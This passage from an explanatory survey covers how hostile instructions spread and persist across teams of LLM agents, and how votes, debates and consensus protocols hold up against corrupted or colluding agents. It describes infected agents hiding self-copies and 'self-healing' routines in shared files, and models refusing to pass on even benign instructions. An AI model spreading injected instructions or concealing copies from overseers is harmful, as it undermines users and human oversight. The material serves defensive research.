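A self-copying instruction that Notes has saved, like a false account number, stays in the system after the electrician cleans the page and the user restarts Browser. It can also reach agents added after the attack. If the user adds an agent for travel bookings and Planner briefs it from the saved notes, the new agent starts work with the instruction in its context, even though it has had no contact with a corrupted agent.

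In the infection model, storage lowers the recovery rate, γ. The altered image in *Agent Smith* eventually dropped out of a full album, but a notes file may keep everything until someone deletes it. If nobody does, γ is zero, and any transmission rate above zero exceeds the threshold for spread.

How well a stored copy spreads depends on where it is stored. The chain experiments compared carriers that had the instruction in SOUL.md with carriers that had it only in another file.

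| | In SOUL.md | Only in another file |
|---|---|---|
| Share of infected agents | 88% | 12% |
| Infected the next agent | 55% | 17% |
| Failed because the carrier did not pass it on | 23% | 68% |
| Failed because the other agent did not adopt it | 22% | 14% |

An agent with the instruction in its system prompt reads it at the start of every session, whereas agents with it in an ordinary file often missed or ignored it. As a rule of thumb, Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that an instruction with infection probability p per meeting tends to spread exponentially if agents meet more than 1/p others. At 55 percent, two meetings are enough, and at 17 percent it takes six. A system in which agents can't edit their own standing instructions should therefore be considerably harder to infect, though the same text might still spread through notes that agents routinely consult.

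The infected programmer agents in the team experiments copied the belief to places where a person might not look. One of their programs added it to the top of each file in a folder. A separate command put a slogan in a terminal start-up file in the shared workspace. One agent recorded in its memory that it had written a "self-healing" routine to watch over these files. Deleting an agent's context leaves these copies in place.

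Other infected agents can also reinfect an agent that has been cleaned. If the user cleans one agent and leaves four infected, the cleaned agent may pick up the instruction again in its next exchange. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect that, once an instruction has spread widely, repairing the system would require resetting most of the infected agents at once.

### What does resistance cost?

Agents in a team have to act on each other's messages, and some legitimate instructions are supposed to spread. For example, a planning agent might tell the other agents to report all amounts in euros from now on, and to pass that instruction on to any agent they give work to. This instruction differs from a self-copying attack mainly in its purpose, so an agent that refuses to pass on instructions will refuse this one too.

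In *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (AAAI 2025), Peigné-Lefebvre, Kniejski and colleagues simulated agents that ran a chemical plant together and corrupted one of them. Its malicious instructions spread to other agents over several handoffs. The researchers tried two kinds of defense. One added a general safety instruction to the agents' prompts, and the other, which they call vaccination, gave agents false memories of having handled a malicious message safely. Both reduced the spread but tended to make the agents worse at working together.

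Newer models show signs of the same tension. Claude Sonnet 4.6 objected so strongly to copying instructions that the researchers could not get even harmless ones to spread. Gemini 3.1 Pro told its partner that it would not take part in self-replicating protocols, even if the current one was benign. This caution is sensible in an open network, but in a company's own team of agents it could stop a legitimate change of procedure halfway.

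A warning specifically about self-spreading text may interfere less with agents' ordinary work than general suspicion would, because most messages in a working team don't include a request to pass them on. The comparison in *Mind Viruses* measures how many agents became infected but not how well warned agents do their ordinary work, so it doesn't settle this. A developer who adds the warning should check that routine instructions still reach every agent that needs them.

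## How many corrupted agents can a group decision withstand?

A developer can give several agents the same question and act on the majority's answer, so that no single agent decides. Suppose seven agents vote on whether the electrician's invoice is genuine. Each honest agent is right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, and every corrupted agent votes for the wrong answer. The group then decides correctly only if at least four honest agents vote correctly.

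With two corrupted agents, at least four of the five honest ones must be right. The probability of this is

0.8^5 + 5 × 0.8^4 × 0.2 ≈ 0.33 + 0.41 = 0.74

The first term is the chance that all five are right, and the second is the chance that exactly four are. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of corrupted agents and compares the vote with believing one of the seven agents chosen at random.

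| Corrupted agents | Correct votes needed | Majority is right | A random agent is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 of 7 honest agents | 97% | 80% |
| 1 | 4 of 6 | 90% | 69% |
| 2 | 4 of 5 | 74% | 57% |
| 3 | 4 of 4 | 41% | 46% |

With four corrupted agents, the group is always wrong. With three, honest agents still outnumber corrupted ones, but the vote does worse than either a random pick or a coin toss. An honest majority is therefore not enough to protect the vote if honest agents make mistakes.

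In a very large group, chance averages out. If honest agents are right with probability p and a share c of the group is corrupted, the share of correct votes is close to p(1 − c). This exceeds one half when

c < 1 − 1/(2p)

If honest agents are correct with probability p = 0.6, the group can withstand corruption of up to 17 percent of its members. This limit rises to 37.5 percent at p = 0.8 and 47 percent at p = 0.95. A developer can therefore help the group withstand more corrupted agents by making the honest agents more accurate, as well as by adding more of them.

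The calculation holds only if the number of corrupted agents stays fixed and the honest agents err independently. Real systems often violate these conditions. For example, a self-copying instruction can corrupt more agents.

### Honest agents that share a model

Agents that share a model don't err independently. In the extreme case, all honest agents are right together or wrong together. A majority vote of seven agents is then right 80 percent of the time, whether zero, one, two or three of them are corrupted. Compared with independent agents, the group loses the benefit of voting when nobody attacks (80 instead of 97 percent) but does much better against three corrupted agents (80 instead of 41 percent), because the four honest agents never split.

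That advantage disappears once the attacker can do more than vote, since whatever misleads one copy of a model will probably mislead the others. *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence. The attacker in this paper knows which model one agent runs on but nothing about the rest of the group. The attacker searches for a string of tokens that, when added to the question, makes this agent give a chosen wrong answer and keep defending it. To find strings that still work when another agent disagrees, the search has the agent debate a copy of itself that objects whenever the agent gives the attacker's answer.

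In the main test, two agents discussed whether a harmful request was safe, and the attack succeeded if both called it safe in the end. When the two agents ran on the same model, the attack succeeded 80 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model. Pairing different models lowered the success rate on average, to a median of about 20 percent across the 30 pairings, but individual rates ranged from 4 to 97 percent. Llama 3 was easily persuaded as a partner, whereas Vicuna, an older open model, was persuaded at most 14 percent of the time.

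In tests with up to 101 agents, the attack generally succeeded less often as the group grew. All the models were small or old by 2026 standards, so the comparison between same-model and mixed pairs is more informative than the success rates.

Yang and colleagues add that agents can lose their independence when they share prompts or sources. Five different models that read the same falsified invoice may all approve it, so their agreement is little stronger evidence than one approval.

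### When agents argue before they decide

In a multi-agent debate, each agent answers alone, then reads the others' answers and revises its own over one or more rounds. Debate can correct honest mistakes, but a corrupted agent can use it to spread false answers.

In an early test, *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) had three agents debate for three rounds, with one instructed to defend a wrong answer. The majority's accuracy dropped by 10 to almost 40 percent compared with debates among honest agents, and adding agents or rounds helped little.

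Some of that loss would occur even if the adversary persuaded no one. With two possible answers and honest agents that are right 80 percent of the time, a majority of three honest agents is right 90 percent of the time. If an adversary that always votes wrong replaces one of them, the other two must both be right, which happens 64 percent of the time. The change between the first and last rounds of the attacked debates is a better measure of persuasion. With GPT-3.5, accuracy fell by 20 to 30 percentage points between those rounds, and the honest agents increasingly agreed with the adversary. With GPT-4o, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 9, and agreement with the adversary declined on all four sets of questions.

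Newer results are more reassuring about persuasion. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested debates among five agents with one round of discussion. It counts an attack as successful if it turns an answer that was right without the attack into a wrong one. Colluding agents all defend the same wrong answer, independent ones each choose their own, and inconsistent ones send different answers to different agents. The table gives attack success rates with GPT-4o.

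| Corrupted agents, of five | Colluding | Independent | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 8% | not reported |
| 2 | 17% | 11% | not reported |
| 3 | 28% | 11% | 6% |

The percentages in the bottom row fit 15, 6 and 3 questions out of 53, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance. The advantage of collusion with three corrupted agents is less likely to be. Three colluders succeeded 7 percent of the time when every agent and the orchestrator ran on GPT-5 instead, and 3 percent of the time when they all ran on GPT-6 Astra.

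Three colluders out of five usually lost, though they would have won every majority vote, because these debates end with an orchestrator that reads the arguments and evidence and then makes its own decision. In one example, the researchers planted forged documents in the sources of three agents, which then answered "Clarke". The other two answered "Clauser", and the orchestrator correctly chose Clauser after comparing the evidence. This protection depends entirely on the orchestrator. When the attacker rewrote the orchestrator's instructions, the final answer was wrong every time.

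At most 3.3 percent of the honest agents that began with the right answer switched to a wrong one. But honest agents can also abandon the right answer without adopting a wrong one. In a recorded debate about a film, three colluders insisted on *Endgame*, and the two honest agents changed their answers from the correct *Avatar* to "inconclusive" and "ambiguous". The orchestrator then chose *Endgame*.

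Agents may also be easier to talk into an action than into a false answer. In another *MADBench* case, the user wanted only an address changed, but a shared file contained a hidden instruction to open a bill, which contained an instruction to pay. An agent working alone opened the bill but did not pay it. In a group of five, two agents initially recommended paying, and all five recommended it after one round of debate. The orchestrator then sent $98.70. One case doesn't establish how common this is, but it is a reason not to rely on debate to protect privileged tools.

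### Colluding without lying

Colluding agents can mislead using only true statements. Suppose several of them tell Planner that the electrician moved offices in March, that firms often change banks when they move, and that a business with a similar name opened an account in March. All three could be true, and Planner might still conclude that it should pay into the new account.

*Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) automated this kind of deception in a simulated social network built from real rumors. One agent drafts a misleading story from true fragments, and a second orders the fragments to suggest a false cause. A third plays the role of the intended victim and sends the draft back until it is convincing. Fake accounts then post the fragments one at a time, so they seem to come from unrelated people.

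The attack succeeded 74.4 percent of the time on proprietary models and 70.6 percent on open-weight models. The deceived agents then published conclusions that they treated as true, which deceived other models acting as judges more than 60 percent of the time. Models trained for reasoning were more vulnerable than others, perhaps because they do more reasoning to connect the fragments.

The experiment didn't include a vote, so these rates can't be used in the calculation for seven agents, but they point to a weakness that a vote would share. A filter that checks whether each message is true would let every fragment through, and honest agents that read the same fragments could reach the same false conclusion and outvote agents that hadn't seen them.

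### The classical limit of one third

So far someone trustworthy has collected the votes. In a network without a center, each agent has to count for itself, and a corrupted agent can tell one neighbor "pay" and another "hold". Computer scientists have studied this problem since long before language models. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, described it as a commander who sends an order to several lieutenants, any of whom may be traitors, as may the commander. They set two requirements:

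1. All loyal lieutenants carry out the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant carries out the order that the commander sent.

"The Byzantine Generals Problem" proved that without signatures, loyal participants can be guaranteed to agree on a leader's order only if there are more than three times as many participants as traitors. One traitor therefore requires at least four participants, two require seven, and three require ten.

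The proof starts with three participants, one of whom is a traitor. Suppose Planner is the commander, and Bank and Notes can also write to each other.

- **Notes is corrupted.** Planner sends "pay" to both. Notes falsely tells Bank that Planner said "hold". Planner is honest, so Bank has to pay.
- **Planner is corrupted.** Planner sends "pay" to Bank and "hold" to Notes. Notes truthfully tells Bank that Planner said "hold".

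Bank receives "pay" from Planner and "hold" from Notes in both cases, so it has to pay in both. When Planner is the corrupted one, Notes receives "hold" from Planner and "pay" from Bank, exactly as it would if Planner were honest and Bank were lying, so it has to hold. The two honest agents then do different things, and no rule for reading the messages can prevent it.

The result extends to larger groups. If some method let 3f agents withstand f traitors, three agents could each simulate f of them and so solve the three-agent problem, which is impossible.

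With a fourth agent, the honest agents can agree even if one agent is corrupted. The three lieutenants tell one another what Planner said, and each follows the majority of the three versions it has. If a lieutenant is corrupted, each honest lieutenant has two true versions and at most one false version, so it follows Planner's actual order. If Planner is corrupted, all three lieutenants pass on its orders faithfully, so they compare the same three versions and reach the same decision.

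#### What signatures change

If Planner signs its orders and nobody can forge the signature, Notes can no longer invent a "hold" from Planner. If a corrupted Planner signs both "pay" and "hold", Bank and Notes discover the contradiction when they compare messages, and both can follow a default they agreed on earlier, such as holding. With signatures, honest agents can agree on an order no matter how many other agents are corrupted, provided messages arrive within a known time.

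A corrupted Planner can still sign a harmful order, and all the honest agents will then agree to pay the attacker. The problem is also harder when each agent starts with its own answer and the group must adopt any answer that all the honest agents share. Even with signatures, this requires an honest majority, because otherwise the traitors could present their own answer exactly as the honest agents present theirs.

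### A claim that six corrupted agents of seven are tolerable

The one-third limit allows two malicious agents in a group of seven. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* that language-model agents can reach correct group answers even when six out of seven are malicious.

The CP-WBFT method gives more weight to confident agents. Each agent produces an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, and adopts a neighbor's answer if the neighbor is more confident. The group then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties.

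The researchers measured confidence in two ways. Either the agent stated a number, or a small classifier estimated from the model's internal activations whether the answer was correct. They trained the classifier on answers they had marked right or wrong. With the classifier, the group answered every question correctly on all the communication graphs they tried. When every agent could write to every other, the share of individual agents with the right answer rose from 14 percent to 100 percent.

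The "malicious" agents in these tests were weaker models that tried to answer correctly, such as GPT-3.5-turbo alongside an honest GPT-4o-mini. In the arithmetic tests with those two models, 59 to 70 percent of agents were right before the agents communicated. Even if the one honest agent was always right, the six malicious agents must have been right at least half the time. The tests also used only ten questions per dataset, selected because strong models tended to get them right and weak models tended to get them wrong.

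The results show that a group can find its most competent member when the others report their uncertainty honestly, but an attacker would claim to be certain. Reading internal activations doesn't solve this problem when someone else owns the agent, because the owner controls the activations the classifier receives.

The method had been presented as withstanding six malicious agents. Lee and colleagues tested its stated-confidence version against one adversarial agent that always reports a confidence of 1.0. Of the other six agents, four used a stronger model and two used a weaker one. On the 2025 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the stronger agents initially got 78 percent right. After the exchange, with every agent connected to every other, no honest agent was right on any problem.

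### Letting each agent judge for itself

Lee and colleagues propose an alternative, Self-Anchored Consensus, in which agents ignore what others claim about their own reliability. The designer first sets F, the limit on unreliable neighbors per reliable agent, whether those neighbors are attackers or merely mistaken. The method then works as follows:

1. Each agent answers the question and gives its own answer a score from 0 to 1. The scoring prompt tells it to solve the problem again, compare the results and report how likely the answer is to be correct.
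2. Each agent sends its answer to its neighbors.
3. Each agent scores the answers it receives with the same prompt.
4. It looks at the answers that it scored below its own and discards the F lowest of them, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
5. It reads the remaining answers with their scores and either revises its answer or keeps it. It then scores the result.
6. The agents repeat steps 2 to 5 for a fixed number of rounds, six in the experiments.

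With F = 3, an agent that rates its own answer 0.9 and its six neighbors' answers 0.95, 0.9, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 discards the last three and reads the others. If it had rated its own answer only 0.15, it would discard just the two answers rated 0.1, because it never rejects an answer that it rates at least as highly as its own. This makes a confident agent harder to sway than an unsure one, which stays open to correction.

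With seven agents, the method needs 91 calls per question, compared with seven for a simple vote. Each agent makes one call to answer and two calls in each of six rounds, for a total of 7 × (1 + 2 × 6) = 91.

#### How well connected the agents have to be

If agents keep discarding messages, the group may split into camps that no longer influence each other. Lee and colleagues rule this out by requiring the graph to be r-robust, with r at least F + 1. A graph is r-robust if, for any two nonempty groups of agents with no member in common, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbors outside that group.

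Seven agents that can all write to one another meet the condition for F = 3. In any two separate groups of these agents, the smaller group has at most three members. Each member is connected to all the agents outside its group, of which there are at least 7 − 3 = 4, so the graph is 4-robust. It isn't 5-robust, because if the agents split into groups of three and four, each agent in the first group has only four neighbors outside it, and each agent in the second has only three.

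The star-shaped graph of the five-agent assistant is much less robust. If Calendar is one group and Bank is the other, each has just one neighbor, Planner, so the graph is only 1-robust and the condition holds only for F = 0. The assistant would need more links for this method's guarantee to cover even one corrupted agent.

When the condition holds, at least one agent's information can still reach all the others, directly or through intermediaries, even after each agent discards up to F messages. The condition also ensures that no agent keeps an answer that scores lower than the worst-scored answer from a reliable agent. Neither guarantee means that the answers are right.

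#### Results with three corrupted agents

The table compares the two methods when every agent can write to every other agent. The last two columns give the share of problems on which most of the honest agents ended with the right answer. In all but the last test, the honest agents included two weaker models.

| Problems | Stronger honest agents | Adversarial agents | Right at the start | CP-WBFT | Self-Anchored Consensus |
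|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from the MATH benchmark | Four GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 81% | 49% | 78% |
| 30 on common sense | Four GPT-5 | 1 | 83–85% | 17% | 83% |
| AIME 2025 | Four Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1 | 74–78% | 0% | 77% |
| HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition | Four GPT-5.6-sol | 3 | 100% | 10% | 93.3% |

The last row, with three corrupted agents out of seven, is closest to the voting example. Self-Anchored Consensus clearly beats CP-WBFT there, but a comparison with an immediate vote is missing. All four honest agents were right on every problem before the discussion, so an immediate vote among the seven would have been right every time, by at least four to three. The percentages fit 28 correct results out of 30, which means six rounds of discussion turned two right answers into wrong ones.

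The other rows follow a similar pattern. The honest majority finished at about the level where a single stronger agent had started, so the method mostly prevented damage. It helped weaker agents more. On all 500 MATH-500 problems, with small open models and one adversary, they improved from 42 to 55 percent, while the stronger agents improved from 68 to 72 percent. Self-Anchored Consensus therefore makes most sense where agents need to learn from one another and have no trusted party to count their votes.

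### Why this doesn't break the one-third limit

Three corrupted agents out of seven exceed the classical limit of two, but this does not contradict the limit, because Lee and colleagues studied a different and in some ways easier task.

The classical 1982 problem requires all honest participants to reach the same decision every time, whatever the traitors do. Self-Anchored Consensus doesn't meet this requirement, because it allows honest agents to finish with different answers and fails on two problems in 30. The 93.3 percent is an average over one set of problems under one kind of attack.

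An agent given a mathematics problem can also work out the answer itself and reject a false one, even if all its neighbors support it. A lieutenant, by contrast, can't tell which of two contradictory reports is true, because it knows the commander's order only from messages. In principle, an agent that always solved the problem correctly could withstand any number of corrupted neighbors by ignoring them.

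How many corrupted agents a group can withstand therefore depends on whether the other agents can check the answer themselves. If Planner asks several agents to add up the lines of an invoice, each can check the total. If it asks them which bank account the electrician uses, and only Browser has seen the page, the others are in the same position as the lieutenants, and six rounds of scoring will not help them. The harmful actions that worry developers most, such as payments to new accounts, often depend on facts that only one agent has seen.

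### How much depends on the scoring

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on each agent's ability to recognize a right answer. An overconfident agent with a wrong answer may give correct neighbors low scores, discard what they sent and never correct its own answer. A plausible false answer can also score higher than a true one, and the guarantee about scores doesn't help then, even though it still holds.

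The results of the common-sense test suggest noisy judgment. The GPT-5 agents started at 83 percent correct, fell to 67 percent after one round, and were at 70 percent after the fifth before returning to 83 percent after the sixth. With only 30 questions, each swing amounts to a few answers, but the reported result would have looked considerably worse if the experiment had stopped one round earlier.

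The attack was also weak. The adversarial agents replayed answers that a weaker model had given to unrelated questions. A capable solver can easily reject such answers, and the attackers did not argue for a shared false answer. This may explain why adding attackers did no visible harm. In a further test on 30 problems with four GPT-4o-mini agents, the honest majority was right on 87 percent of problems with one attacker, 83 percent with two and 93 percent with three. Lee and colleagues take the lack of a steady decline as support for their robustness condition, but an ineffective attack would produce the same pattern.

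A stronger attacker would have its agents agree on a common mistake, such as the result of forgetting one step in the calculation, and back it with a convincing derivation. The scoring prompt contains the neighbor's answer, so a corrupted agent that can send free text might also include an instruction to award a score of 1.0. Lee and colleagues tested neither attack. Their results show that ignoring self-reported confidence removes one serious weakness, but not whether seven agents can withstand three competent colluders.

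#### Pooling the scores

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) proposes DecentLLMs, a system meant to make judgment less dependent on any one agent. Worker agents answer the question, and each evaluator agent rates every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts. The system combines the evaluators' ratings of each answer and picks the answer with the best combined score.

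DecentLLMs combines the evaluators' ratings using the geometric median, because a few extreme ratings can shift a plain average a long way. This method treats each evaluator's five ratings as a point in five-dimensional space and finds the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. As long as most evaluators are honest, corrupted ones can't move this point arbitrarily far. The design also assumes that most workers are honest, that messages are signed, and that there is a known limit on how long messages take.

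Jo and Park tested the system's resistance by adding corrupted evaluators to eight honest ones. The corrupted evaluators gave full marks to a corrupted worker's answer and zero to everyone else's. The system still picked a correct answer with six corrupted evaluators, but with seven it picked the corrupted worker's answer, even though the honest evaluators were in the majority.

Collusion can explain that failure. If seven colluders submit identical ratings, those ratings all lie at one point, while the ratings of eight honest evaluators who disagree are spread out. If the honest ratings lie in sufficiently different directions from the colluders' point, that point can have the smallest total distance to all the ratings. The honest evaluators did disagree widely, and their total scores for one wrong answer ranged from 17 to 94 out of 100.

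The experiment covers only one question, and the corrupted answer was easy to spot because Jo and Park inserted advertisements and changed numbers at random. Even so, with three to six corrupted evaluators, some honest answers ranked below the corrupted one. A subtler false answer might have won with fewer than seven corrupted evaluators. Like the vote at the beginning, the geometric median tolerates fewer corrupted agents than it should in theory when the honest ones judge poorly.

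### When the attacker can add members

Every limit so far is a number or share of the agents in a known group, so it gives little assurance if the attacker can add agents to the group. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, one participant in a large network can practically always pose as many participants.

Suppose a network has seven honest agents and anyone may join. Four fake identities are enough to break the one-third limit, because the network then has 11 members and would need at least 13 to withstand four corrupted ones. Eight fake identities can outvote the honest agents, even if the honest agents are never wrong. The number of fake identities an attacker needs grows only in proportion to the number of honest agents. With 1,000 honest agents, the attacker needs 500 identities to break the one-third limit and 1,001 to win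 every vote. Creating a new identity for a language-model agent may require only a new name and a copy of the system prompt.

Signatures don't prevent this, since one person can hold many keys and give each fake identity its own valid one. This is a serious concern in open blockchain networks, which DecentLLMs is meant for. DecentLLMs records every answer and rating with its signature, and Jo and Park suggest using the records to reorganize the groups later. That could remove identities that behave badly, but the system still depends on the assumption that most of the agents that joined in the first place were honest.

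Any limit on corrupted agents therefore needs rules on who may join. A company can admit only agents it runs. An open network can require a deposit for each identity, so that attackers get only as many votes as they can pay deposits for. It can also have a trusted registry issue one vote per verified owner. Each rule brings back some central control or favors members with money.

The same problem can arise in a closed system that creates agents during a run. If a corrupted Planner can start new subagents and write their instructions, it can produce as many approving votes as it needs. Counting a parent and all its subagents as one voter would prevent this, as long as the software records which agent created which and no agent can change that record.

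## Does it matter which agent is corrupted and how the agents are connected?

In the five-agent assistant, only Bank can transfer money, so the danger from any other corrupted agent depends partly on how many honest agents it has to get past. A corrupted Browser has to get Planner to order the transfer and Bank to make it, so either of those two honest agents could stop the theft. If the attacker controls Planner, only Bank could stop it, and a corrupted Bank can transfer the money without any other agent's help.

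Suppose the developer now links every agent to every other. Browser can then write to Bank directly, so Bank is the only honest agent left that could stop the attack. Bank also takes messages from four agents instead of one, and any of them could send it a false order.

The new links also let Bank check the information it receives. Notes has last year's account number. In the original layout, Bank can ask for it only through Planner, and a corrupted Planner would make up the answer. With all the links in place, Bank can ask Notes directly.

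The table illustrates this trade-off with invented numbers. Planner and Bank each accept a false order half the time. The first honest agent on the path that has a direct link to Notes also compares the account numbers, which exposes the fraud four times out of five unless the attacker controls Notes. A corrupted Browser in the original layout therefore succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 5 percent.

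| Corrupted agent | Honest agents in the way, original layout | Honest agents in the way, all linked | Theft succeeds, original layout | Theft succeeds, all linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser or Calendar | 2 | 1 | 5% | 10% |
| Notes | 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% |
| Planner | 1 | 1 | 50% | 10% |
| Bank | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The extra links protect the user from a corrupted Planner but make a corrupted Notes twice as dangerous. If no agent used them for checking, the links would only do harm. A corrupted Browser could bypass Planner's check, so its success rate would rise from 5 to 50 percent, while a corrupted Planner's would stay at 50 percent.

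Adding a single link that lets Bank look up account numbers in Notes, but not take orders from it, works better here. A corrupted Planner then succeeds 10 percent of the time. A corrupted Notes still has to go through Planner, so its success rate stays at 25 percent. No arrangement of links helps against a corrupted Bank. Defending against that requires a control on the tool itself, such as the user's approval.

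### The agent that gives the orders

Experiments broadly support the count, though an agent's role matters as well as its distance from the tool. Nöther and colleagues broke down their BAD-ACTS results by attacking and target agent. In the software company, where all messages pass through the CEO, a corrupted CEO got the programmer to take the harmful action 83 percent of the time. The other corrupted agents had to get past the CEO, and they succeeded 6 to 28 percent of the time. These percentages fit 15 of 18 actions for the CEO and at most five for any other agent, so the gap is too large to be chance.

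In the travel-planning system, every agent can write to every other, so a corrupted agent can directly ask the agent that holds a tool to use it. For actions that needed the ticketing agent, the corrupted planner succeeded 36 percent of the time and each of the others 27 percent. The gap was larger when the target was the agent that sends messages: the planner succeeded 77 percent of the time and the others 35 to 54 percent. Nöther and colleagues suggest that the planner did better because agents expect it to hand out tasks, whereas a strange request from the weather agent stands out.

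The newspaper has one exception, which is that a corrupted writer succeeded 94 percent of the time when the attacker wanted the chief editor or the editor to do something, slightly more often than a corrupted chief editor. The researcher's assistant, which is far from the final product, succeeded 9 percent of the time. The writer has no authority, but it produces the text that the editors approve, so being close to the final product can be as useful to an attacker as having authority.

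Which agent is at the center of a star also matters when the agents only answer questions. Zheng and colleagues connected one strong model and six weaker ones in a star. On safety questions, 94 percent of the agents' final answers were right when the strong model was at the center, compared with 34 percent when it was at the edge. On arithmetic, 87 percent were right with the strong model at the center and 74 percent with it at the edge. The weaker models were again trying to answer correctly, so these figures measure how well a competent agent can spread its answers from each position and are only weak evidence about resistance to an attacker.

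### Six systems with one faulty agent each

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is the most cited comparison of structures. It sorts six existing systems into three structures. In a linear structure, each agent passes its work to the next. In a flat one, all agents talk to each other as equals. In a hierarchical one, some agents discuss the work among themselves and another oversees them. The researchers made one agent in each system faulty and measured how far the system's score fell on a scale from 0 to 100.

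The average drop was 5.5 points for hierarchical systems, 10.5 for flat ones and 23.7 for linear ones. The order was the same with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and with both methods of introducing faults. The paper's conclusion gives different figures for hierarchical systems, 12.1 and 9.2 percent for the two methods, without explaining how they relate to the 5.5-point average.

One method, AutoTransform, has a language model read an agent's instructions, list ways of doing the job subtly wrong, and rewrite the instructions so that the agent keeps its role but makes those mistakes. The other, AutoInject, leaves the agent unchanged and alters its messages. By default, it replaces a fifth of the lines or sentences in every message with well-formed ones that don't do what the task requires. Neither method targets a particular wrong answer or adapts when another agent objects.

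Code scores fell the most, by an average of 22.6 points, followed by mathematics problems with hidden traps (9.9), judging which of two texts is better (5.4) and translation (4.7). One wrong line can make a whole program fail, whereas a translation with one poor phrase still gets most of its marks. Without faults, the multi-agent systems scored about 5 points higher than a single agent, so on code and mathematics one faulty agent more than erased the benefit of using several.

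#### What else differed between the structures

| Structure | System | Number of agents | Faulty agent | Agent that delivers the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | MetaGPT | 5 | Code engineer | Test engineer |
| Linear | Self-collaboration | 3 | Coder | Tester |
| Flat | Camel | 2 | Assistant | "User" |
| Flat | SPP | 2 to 5 | Programmer | AI assistant |
| Hierarchical | MAD | 3 | One of two debaters | Judge |
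| Hierarchical | AgentVerse | 4 | Solver | Critic |

In the linear systems, the faulty agent was the only one assigned to write the code. In MAD, a debate system, the faulty agent was one of two debaters working on the same question, and an honest judge saw both answers. Such a judge would help in any structure. Huang and colleagues attribute the resilience of hierarchical systems to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of the answer, so that resilience may come mostly from having a second answer and an honest judge.

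In the main comparison, the agent that delivers the result is never faulty. A worst-case attacker who could choose any agent in MAD would corrupt the judge, and the honest debaters could not then change the verdict, as in the *MADBench* attack on the orchestrator.

In a follow-up on programming tasks, systems also did worse when the faulty agent was one that gives instructions than when it was one that carries them out. In Camel, where an agent playing the user directs an assistant, the system solved 25.3 percent of problems with a faulty "user" and 29.3 percent with a faulty assistant. MetaGPT solved 22.0 percent with a faulty product manager and 26.8 percent with a faulty coder. Each difference amounts to seven or eight problems out of 164, which could be chance, but both agree with the BAD-ACTS breakdown.

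The task mix was also uneven. Self-collaboration and SPP ran only on code, the most fragile task, while both hierarchical systems ran on all four tasks. If the averages pool every combination of system and task, code makes up two-fifths of the linear and flat results but only a quarter of the hierarchical ones. Based on the average drop for each task, the extra weight on code would add about 2.4 points to the linear and flat drops. That is about half of the 5-point gap between flat and hierarchical systems, but a small part of the 18-point gap between linear and hierarchical ones.

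Some injected errors improved the results. In MAD with GPT-3.5, scores for judging texts rose by up to 12.1 percent, and most of the other improvements were also in hierarchical systems. An obvious mistake sometimes prompted the agents to review the work and also fix errors that were already there. The average drop is smaller because it includes these gains, but an attacker would stop planting errors that help.

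The experiment shows that a pipeline is fragile when only one agent tries to write the code, but not that putting a supervisor over the agents makes them safer.

### Why BAD-ACTS seems to show the opposite

In BAD-ACTS, the hierarchical system (the newspaper) was less safe on seven of the eight models than the personal assistant, which Nöther and colleagues call centralized. The table gives simple averages over the eight models.

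| System | Layout | Attack works with at least one choice of corrupted agent | Average over all choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | Every agent linked to every other | 74% | 42% |
| Newspaper | Layers of editors and writers | 73% | 32% |
| Software company | Everything through the CEO | 68% | 28% |
| Debate | Fixed speaking order | 51% | 31% |
| Personal assistant | Everything through the planner | 50% | 26% |

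The newspaper does worse than the personal assistant by 73 to 50 percent if the attacker can try every agent, but only by 32 to 26 percent for the average corrupted agent. By the first measure, the two centralized systems also differ from each other by 18 points, much more than the software company differs from the newspaper. Each system has its own tasks, tools and list of harmful actions, and these probably explain more of the differences than the layout does.

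The word "hierarchical" also covers different kinds of systems. Huang and colleagues define it as a tree with one agent at the root, which fits the personal assistant and a debate with a judge about equally well. The newspaper has more layers, but its workers do different jobs, so if the image generator produces a forbidden picture, the chief editor has no acceptable one from a second image generator to choose instead.

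The studies also measured different outcomes. Huang and colleagues measured wrong answers with the top agent honest, while Nöther and colleagues measured harmful actions with every agent corrupted in turn, including the top one. A judge can discard a wrong answer before it has any effect, as long as a right one is available, but a harmful action, such as a payment or an email, takes effect before any final review. Both results can be correct, because a hierarchy can protect the quality of an answer while concentrating the power to cause harm in one agent.

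### Which links matter most

*NetSafe* (2024), an early study by Yu, Wang and colleagues, examined how misinformation, bias and harmful content affect agent networks of different shapes. Star-shaped networks were more susceptible than others. Standard measures from graph theory tracked the outcomes less well than measures the researchers designed themselves, which suggests that knowing how the agents are connected isn't enough to predict the effects of an attack.

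In *MESA*, Li, Domico and colleagues (2026) attacked one link between agents at a time, replacing its messages with relevant but false information and leaving the agents themselves unchanged. In their main test, five agents handle refunds, exchanges and warranty claims, and each sees only the records its job requires. An attack succeeds if it turns a correct outcome into a wrong one.

Averaged over the links between agents, the attack succeeded about 35 percent of the time when the agents formed a chain and 10 percent when every agent could write to every other. The most harmful fifth of the links accounted for 59 percent of the successes. In a debate, the average was at most 7 percent. Every agent in a debate sees the whole question, and a false message has less effect on a receiver that already has the facts.

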